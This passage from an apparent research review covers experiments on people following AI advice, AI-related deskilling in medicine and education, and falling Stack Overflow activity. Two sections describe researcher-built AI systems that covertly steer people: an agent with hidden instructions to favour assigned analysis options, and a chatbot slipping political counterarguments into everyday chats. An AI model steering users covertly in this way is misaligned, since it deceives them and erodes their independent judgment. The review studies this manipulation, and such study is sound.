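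Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that. Three leading models that the researchers also tried were frequently right on every question except the hardest, so it was reasonable to expect good answers from an AI. If a person thinks the AI is right with probability *a*, copying it earns 10*a* − 10(1 − *a*) cents on average, which is positive whenever *a* is above one half. The experiments therefore give little reason to call participants foolish for trusting the AI, but they do show how rarely people recognised a wrong answer, including people who would have got the question right on their own.

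For a population, getting fewer "I don't know" answers may matter as much as the lost accuracy. People who are confidently wrong, unlike those who know they don't know, have no reason to look for the answer and may pass the error on. The errors also stop being independent. In all but the first experiment, each question had only three stored AI answers, so people who copied them made the same few mistakes.

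### Advice that is sometimes right

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examined both good and bad AI advice. Its 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer.

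Shaw and Nave call the result "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People accepted the AI's wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026). In the first experiment, access to an accurate assistant raised the share of right answers by about 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, and access to a faulty one lowered it by about 15. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

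Combining the two effects gives an estimate of how accurate an AI must be for access to it to help. If it is right with probability *a*, the average change is 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) points, which is positive when *a* is above 0.375. An AI that solved half of these puzzles would therefore still raise the average, as long as people consulted and followed it as often as they did in the experiment. Leading models now solve nearly all puzzles of this kind. Planting errors helps measure how much harm a wrong answer does, but it makes that harm much more frequent than it would be where advice is usually right.

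People who trusted AI less or enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to reject its wrong answers. Neither time pressure nor rewards for accuracy removed the pattern.

### Experts working with an agent that takes sides

People answering film trivia for a few cents have little reason to think hard. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, working with the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* an experiment on professionals doing work much closer to their own. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent roughly an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and then recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for its members.

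The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Participants could measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms by adjusting for existing differences or by looking at changes over time. They could assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option.

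Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. On a simple reading, the coin determined 72% of the decisions, and participants would have chosen the same option either way in the other 28%. Half of that 28% matched the agent's choice by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

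The agent also took a side on the final recommendation, but the effect was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). By then, the earlier choices had already done much to determine the outcome. Using only the four coin tosses on those choices, an exploratory analysis correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

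Most participants did not acknowledge this influence when they described their work. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had decided the agent's position in advance, according to KIberblick's German account of the study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

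Professionals have misjudged such influences before. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed manipulated listing prices to estate agents and students. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. The evidence from the analysts is less clear. People who have to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they got them, and the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so some may have known that they were going along with the AI agent.

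#### Better work, but less independent

Because both options were defensible, following the agent was never an error, and the experiment can't show that deference made anyone less accurate. The agent may well have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 86% because all 50 participants had an agent, so the coin toss didn't determine which analyses were done with AI.

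People who follow the same agent lose independence. If analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four decisions, two of them would make the same choice half the time and, assuming each decision is separate from the others, agree on all four once in 16 cases. If both follow the same agent 86% of the time, they make the same choice with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, and agree on all four about a third of the time. A reader would take two matching analyses as confirmation of each other, although much of the agreement would come from the agent.

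In the experiment, the researchers used coin tosses to give participants agents with different preferences. Ordinary users don't have this protection against all getting the same advice. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If most analysts used one system, they could therefore disagree much less about how to analyse the same data, and this would also affect research on AI safety.

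Some features of the design probably increased the influence. An agent told to argue for one side explains the case for the alternative less often than it otherwise might. KIberblick adds that participants were new to farming, that almost a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. No participant worked with a human colleague who had similar instructions, so it is unclear how much of the influence is specific to AI.

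### Radiologists who discount good advice

Radiologists behaved quite differently in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the image alone or with an AI's estimated probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

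The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, who could have improved considerably by adopting its estimates. When the radiologists saw these estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

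Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two errors. The first, which they call automation neglect, is giving the AI too little weight. This alone would lose only part of the AI's benefit. The second is treating the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it comes partly from the same image the radiologist has just examined.

A hypothetical case shows how the second error can do harm. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one patient's scan and puts the probability of disease at 70%. The AI, reacting to the same shadow, also reports 70%. Because both estimates rest on the same evidence, the probability is still about 70%. A radiologist who treated them as independent would raise the odds from 7:3 to 49:9, which is a probability of 84%.

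The radiologists weighed the AI's output alongside their own reasons, as Lange recommends, but did so badly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people learn to combine the information correctly, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

Some fact-checkers have also discounted AI advice, but mainly because they overestimated how much they knew themselves. In an interview with Krass (2025), published as *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring says they saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when it was 95% confident.

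Discounting good advice makes people less accurate, but their answers depend more on their own judgment. For example, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight is less likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

AI can also offer opinions to people who haven't asked for them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The researchers instructed it to do so only when there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against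 their position.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert arguments runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so their true effect on votes could be zero.

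The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the users in the covert group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

The rarity of opposing arguments explains only part of the covert chatbot's weak effect. Assignment to the chatbot increased the share of people who met an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for such arguments met more than twice as many as users with few openings, but did not change their opinions more.

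The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and that of many covert arguments days or weeks later. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 three weeks later.

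Stronger attempts at covert persuasion would be easier to notice. Even this restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might have more success.

### Why people copy in some settings and not in others

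These experiments disagree partly because of how researchers score the same behaviour. Someone who moves halfway towards an AI's answer relies on it too much if the answer is wrong and too little if it is right. The AI in the film quiz was almost always wrong, while the one in the radiology experiment was better than most of the people using it. The same habit could therefore count as over-reliance in the film quiz and under-reliance in the radiology experiment.

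The participants also differed in what they had to go on. The radiologists had an image and years of practice reading such images. The analysts had relevant training too, but often had not yet formed an opinion on the decision that the agent could overturn. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

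AI can sway people who already hold an opinion. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched. The users who openly discussed basic income also had opinions beforehand, and one conversation shifted the views of many of them. By contrast, users weren't paying attention to the covert arguments, which appeared in passing while they were trying to do something else.

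It probably also matters that the analysts had to choose a method to finish their analysis, and accepting the agent's suggestion completed that step. People can get help with a household budget without settling their view of basic income. The form of the advice may also matter, because the agent gave arguments that people could reuse, whereas the radiologists saw only a probability. This is a guess, since none of the experiments varied only the form of the advice.

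The copiers in Rogers' model look for answers, so the film quiz, the puzzles and the data analysis are closer to his model than the covert chatbot is. The persuasion experiment is reassuring about opinions that a company might want to spread on a subject its users seldom raise, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when people bring their own questions to an AI.

### What makes people check

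Critical social learning rescues a population from Rogers' paradox only if people catch enough wrong answers. In the earlier example with free checks, where the world changes once in ten generations, catching half of the wrong copies was enough to keep 91% of people right. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only about one wrong answer in five. At that rate the share who are right, *q*, settles where

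*q* = 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − 0.9*q*),

because a copy is right with probability 0.9*q* and a fifth of the failures lead someone to find out the truth. This gives *q* = 0.71 and an average payoff of about 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 that people get by learning everything for themselves. Checking this poor is no solution to the paradox.

A real population might do better than participants given a few unfamiliar puzzles. If an AI were often out of date, its users might grow suspicious and catch more of its mistakes, or go back to finding things out themselves, as people in the models do. None of these experiments could detect such a change, because none followed a population in which one person's answers became part of the next person's advice.

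#### Money and accountability

Financial rewards make people somewhat more careful. In the film quiz with advice on request, money reduced the average number of questions on which participants asked the AI for help from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. When advice appeared automatically, money raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, even though everyone saw the AI's suggestion. Some participants could evidently overrule the AI but needed a reason to do so.

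But in both experiments, the payments closed only about a third of the gap in accuracy between people with and without the AI. In an earlier version of the quiz, which mentioned the payments just once at the start, they hardly narrowed the gap. Larger payments might narrow it further. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2000 study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced automation bias by holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

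#### Answering first and stopping to think

Evidence is mixed on whether committing to an answer before seeing the AI's protects people's judgment. In one version of the radiology experiment, participants assessed each case first without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. The analysts who switched sides had also formed a view before the agent disagreed with them, though they had chosen when to form it.

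Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a more encouraging result in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people think before accepting it, for example by requiring an initial answer or making them wait. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, so those most inclined to defer to AI may gain least.

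Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or present the strongest argument for each option, but they did not test either idea. Turner thinks analysts can already get some of the benefit by giving their agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Seeing arguments for both sides would at least make the user aware that there was a decision to make, even if it didn't settle which option is right.

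#### Showing how sure the AI is

Displaying an AI's uncertainty helps only people who know how to use it, by following the AI when its confidence is high and relying on themselves when it is low. The radiologists saw a probability for every disease, but the uncertain estimates still made their diagnoses worse. The fact-checkers also saw the AI's confidence, and they sometimes overruled it when its confidence was very high.

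Moehring suggests teaching people to combine probabilities, or training AI systems to focus on evidence their users are not already examining. A radiologist who reads the image well might then get an AI trained to detect other evidence in it, even if another system would be more accurate on its own. The radiologist and the AI would be less likely to err on the same cases, so the radiologist would be right to treat the AI's estimate as a second opinion.

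## Skill without the AI, after working with it

People in the last section's experiments could consult an AI while they worked. In the models, a population can get stuck relying on AI if doing so makes it harder to go back to learning, so it also matters what the same people can do once the AI is gone.

People can end up unable to manage without AI in two ways. A doctor may lose a skill through lack of practice, while a trainee who has always had AI may never acquire it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. De-skilling is easier to fix, at least in principle, because people can resume practice. It is also easier to notice, because the doctor's results can be compared with earlier ones. A trainee has no earlier results, and a profession with many experienced members may not notice that its trainees lack the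 skill until those members retire.

### Experienced doctors when the AI is off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors find and remove growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

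The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The comparison over time is the weak point, because the two periods differed in more than the presence of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the extra workload could have lowered detection. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed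 from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't reflect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the criticisms, adds that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent looking.

The detection rate with the AI switched on, 25.3% in the months after the system arrived, is another reason for doubt. It was higher than the rate without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before, although the drop from 28.4% could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked useful in earlier trials partly because doctors in those trials did worse whenever it was off. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be lower than before, even if no doctor had lost any skill.

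The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, whose drop was small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly 26 of them seen by the women. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, which would also happen if those starting rates had been high partly by luck.

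The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Some critics object that this fall was not statistically significant, but it was about the same proportionally as the fall in the detection rate, only measured less precisely, so their objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. That is more reassuring for patients, though advanced adenomas are often larger and so easier to see.

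Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. They use this to dismiss other gradual changes as an explanation, but it is an equally good reason to doubt a gradual loss of skill. They suggest that people who get used to AI are less motivated and focused when it is off. Such a lapse of attention could begin within weeks and end just as quickly.

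#### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian follow-up fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
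|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so AI might have a harmful effect while doctors are using it that fades after they stop.

The Norwegian results don't exclude a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, and without a comparison group that never used AI, their progress could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*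 calls this a "reassuring signal", but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could again have hidden some harm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. It is plausible that doctors who have worked with AI do worse on days without it, but so far there is no good evidence that the effect lasts.

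#### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have long handed routine work to machines. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues note in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most of the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills remained good, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

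The experiment compared the pilots' skills with each other, not with their own earlier performance, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that the physical part of a job may survive disuse better than the ability to keep track of what is going on, which is the kind of work most chatbot users hand over.

### Learning something new with a chatbot

Experiments on whether people acquire a skill in the first place are easier to run. Researchers can randomly choose which learners get AI and then test everyone without it.

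In the autumn of 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only books and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version that had been given the solutions and common mistakes and gave hints instead of answers.

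Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then quizzed them on it. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant during the tasks that could write all the code. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems online, then took the AI away without warning for the last three. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates in a proctored laboratory 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed AI could use any ordinary chatbot as they liked.

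The table shows how everybody did on the tests without AI.

| Experiment | Learned with AI | Learned without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 27% | 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring version | 32% | 32% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 64% | 56% |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 54% | 50% |

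(The averages for the programmers come from Anthropic, where Tamkin works.)

Students with the plain chatbot scored 42% on the practice problems, compared with 28% for those with only books and 65% for those with the tutoring version. On the exam, however, the plain chatbot group scored lower than the group with only books. Students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they studied.

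Liu and colleagues had found a much larger gap in their first experiment, 57% against 74%, but part of it came from how they selected participants. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass this test. When they used a separate pretest, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. This is a far smaller effect than in the simulations by Collins and colleagues. If their penalty of a tenth per use had applied to all eleven practice problems, these participants would have fallen from 77% to 24%.

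#### Who does the work

Most of the disagreement between these results has to do with what people used the AI for. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The people who took answers also skipped more of the final problems, although skipping gained them nothing. Their scores may therefore have fallen partly because they were less willing to try, rather than less skilled, as with the doctors.

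Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of working with the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it until it was clear | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
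| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. Programmers who handed everything to the AI saved a few minutes. Those who had it fix errors saved no time and learned the least. Overall, people with the assistant were not significantly faster than people without it.

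These comparisons are only suggestive, because the participants chose how to use the AI. A programmer who asks how something works may be more curious or more able than one who pastes in the answer. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked a simulated AI for help did worse after it was removed.

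The two versions of the chatbot in the Turkish school are better evidence, since students did not choose between them. The version that withheld answers removed nearly all of the harm. It also made fewer mistakes than the plain chatbot, which gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found that students' exam results depended little on how often the plain chatbot erred on the matching practice problem. The harm came mainly from students using it as a "crutch", typically by asking it for the answer. Today's models rarely fail at school mathematics, so they would raise the practice scores without removing this problem.

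#### Why the undergraduates gained

The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment also had an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards, and they still learned more. One reason is that most of them used it as a tutor. The researchers used the chat logs to classify 61% of users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The 9% who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI.

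The task also gave students a useful way to spend the time the AI saved them. Everyone had the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent a smaller share of their study time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, they might have finished early instead. The tests also asked mainly about facts and mechanisms, which a chatbot can explain well. People learn to solve equations or find bugs largely through practice, and in those tasks the AI did the work they would have practiced on.

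### AI that people design for teaching

The largest trial so far found that AI can improve how well students perform without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Classes were randomly assigned to get the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when classes are weighted equally and by 0.32 when students are. A gain of 0.26 would move a median student to about the 60th percentile.

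The class-level figure has a wide margin of error, from 0.02 to 0.51, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked, though most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Students in the comparison classes could presumably ask an ordinary chatbot at home, so the trial probably compares well-designed AI with whatever students were already using, rather than with no AI.

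Other recent experiments suggest something similar. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback on how they were using AI copied fewer answers. The feedback also kept their scores without AI from falling much below those of people who had never had it, but did not raise them above that group's.

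Evidence on working adults is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved what senior patent lawyers later wrote without it, but not what junior ones wrote. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see why a draft was good. If so, people with less experience, who most need to learn, are less able to learn from finished work.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a widely reported study, is weaker evidence about later skill than its publicity suggests. It used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group. This would be expected if ChatGPT was doing some of the work, and it doesn't show that these people later wrote worse. In the final session, people who had used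 ChatGPT wrote without it and vice versa, but only 18 people took part.

### Better results and untested skill

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomized Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial did not test how well the radiologists who used AI would read images without it.

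How much the loss of skill matters depends partly on how often the AI is unavailable. In the Turkish experiment, the plain chatbot raised students' scores by 13.7 points when they had it and lowered them by 5.4 when they didn't. If it is available for a share *s* of problems, the average change is 13.7*s* − 5.4(1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* is above 0.28. By this rough estimate, students who could use even a fairly poor chatbot for a third of their problems would score higher on average than if they had never used it.

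However, the calculation gives every problem equal weight and counts only right answers. A hospital may need unaided skill mainly when the system fails or misses a cancer.

### When an unused skill is no loss

The calculator is the usual counterexample to worries about lost skills. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. The evidence on calculators is also fairly reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to harm basic skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also weighs the record of earlier technologies against the fear of deskilling.

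These results come from students who also had ordinary teaching and so kept practising. They were closer to the Turkish students who had the tutoring version than to those who asked for the answer.

Arithmetic is also unusually safe to hand over to a machine. A calculator is almost never wrong, and the answer to 17 × 24 does not go out of date, so Rogers' paradox does not arise. A calculator also doesn't learn from what its users write down. Much the same is true of an AI that solves an equation, and as these systems become more reliable, there is less reason to practise routine algebra for its own sake. But someone who asks an AI which drug is safest or what the law requires is copying an answer that can change, and somebody has to notice when it does.

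Some skills are worth keeping because others depend on them. The fourth-graders may have suffered because they still needed arithmetic to learn what came next. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction among programming skills. Their quiz tested whether people could read code, understand the concepts and find errors. They left out code writing so that small syntax mistakes, which anyone can fix with a web search or an AI, wouldn't count. The gap between those with and without AI was largest in finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more of them and had to fix them alone. Losing that skill matters more than forgetting syntax, because a programmer who can't find errors has little chance of catching the AI's.

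### Years of use and the way back

The learning experiments lasted between 15 minutes and a few semesters, whereas the models describe populations that rely on AI for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has the longest record, covering millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the analysis compares problems that chatbots solve easily with other problems, and students working with and without supervision.

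Studies with repeated sessions have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they used AI, declined over several weeks, and another that found no later loss.

Long studies will also have trouble finding a comparison group that doesn't use AI. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment online, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Liu and colleagues also asked online participants not to use AI, so their comparison may be less reliable than one from a supervised exam.

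Hardly anyone has tested whether lost skill comes back. Pedersen and colleagues examined doctors after the AI was gone, but not on AI-free days during the period when they were using it, so the study could have missed a temporary drop in skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which some clinics would start with AI and others without, and then swap. This would separate the effect of AI from the effects of events such as the suspended screening programme. A final period without AI at all the clinics would show how fast any lost skill returns.

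For people who never acquired the skill, researchers would need a different test. They could train some novices with AI and some without, give both groups the same unaided practice afterwards, and see whether the first group catches up. The result would matter a good deal to models of lasting dependence, because Park and colleagues assume that people who start from nothing relearn very slowly, and no experiment has yet measured how slowly.

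## Records of public knowledge since chatbots spread

If people now ask chatbots what they used to ask each other, the change should be visible on the websites where they asked in public. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and Wikipedia, which counts its readers and stores every edit, both keep detailed records. Developers have trained language models on both sites, so a fall in contributions would reduce the supply of fresh text in Le's model. It would not prove that people know less, because what people post and read is only loosely related to what they know.

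### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen by more than 99% since ChatGPT appeared. The figures below come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which took them from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
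| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the real fall is probably steeper still.

The decline began more than eight years before ChatGPT was released. Many programmers blame it on the site's habit of closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. But between the peak and that release, the number of questions fell by only about 0.6% a month. At that rate, programmers would still have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

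AI may have directly replaced only some of the missing questions. A question-and-answer site needs people to answer questions, so once some users leave, others have less reason to stay.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. These were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was not yet much help. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these sites. The version published in 2024 put the fall at about 25% within six months. The same comparison would not work today, because China now has strong chatbots and AI is very good at mathematics.

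Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tracked 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages until November 2025. By then, new questions were about 80% below the trend of the two years before ChatGPT. Questions declined for all 30 languages, and tended to decline fastest for those that had the most before ChatGPT, as one would expect if AI helps most where it has the most text to learn from. They also cite earlier work that found no comparable fall on Reddit, where people go more for social contact, so programmers do not seem to have lost interest in online communities generally.

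#### Routine questions and new ones

Losing questions does little harm if they have already been answered. To find out what kinds of questions disappeared, Han and colleagues had an AI model sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty, after checking its ratings against those of human annotators. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

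Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while more complex knowledge persists, but their conclusion rests on shares of a total that was itself collapsing. Basic questions declined faster, but most advanced questions disappeared too. If the whole site followed the same pattern as Python, basic questions fell from about 37,000 in November 2022 to about 280 in December 2025, and advanced questions from about 16,000 to about 2,200. In September 2026 there were fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind.

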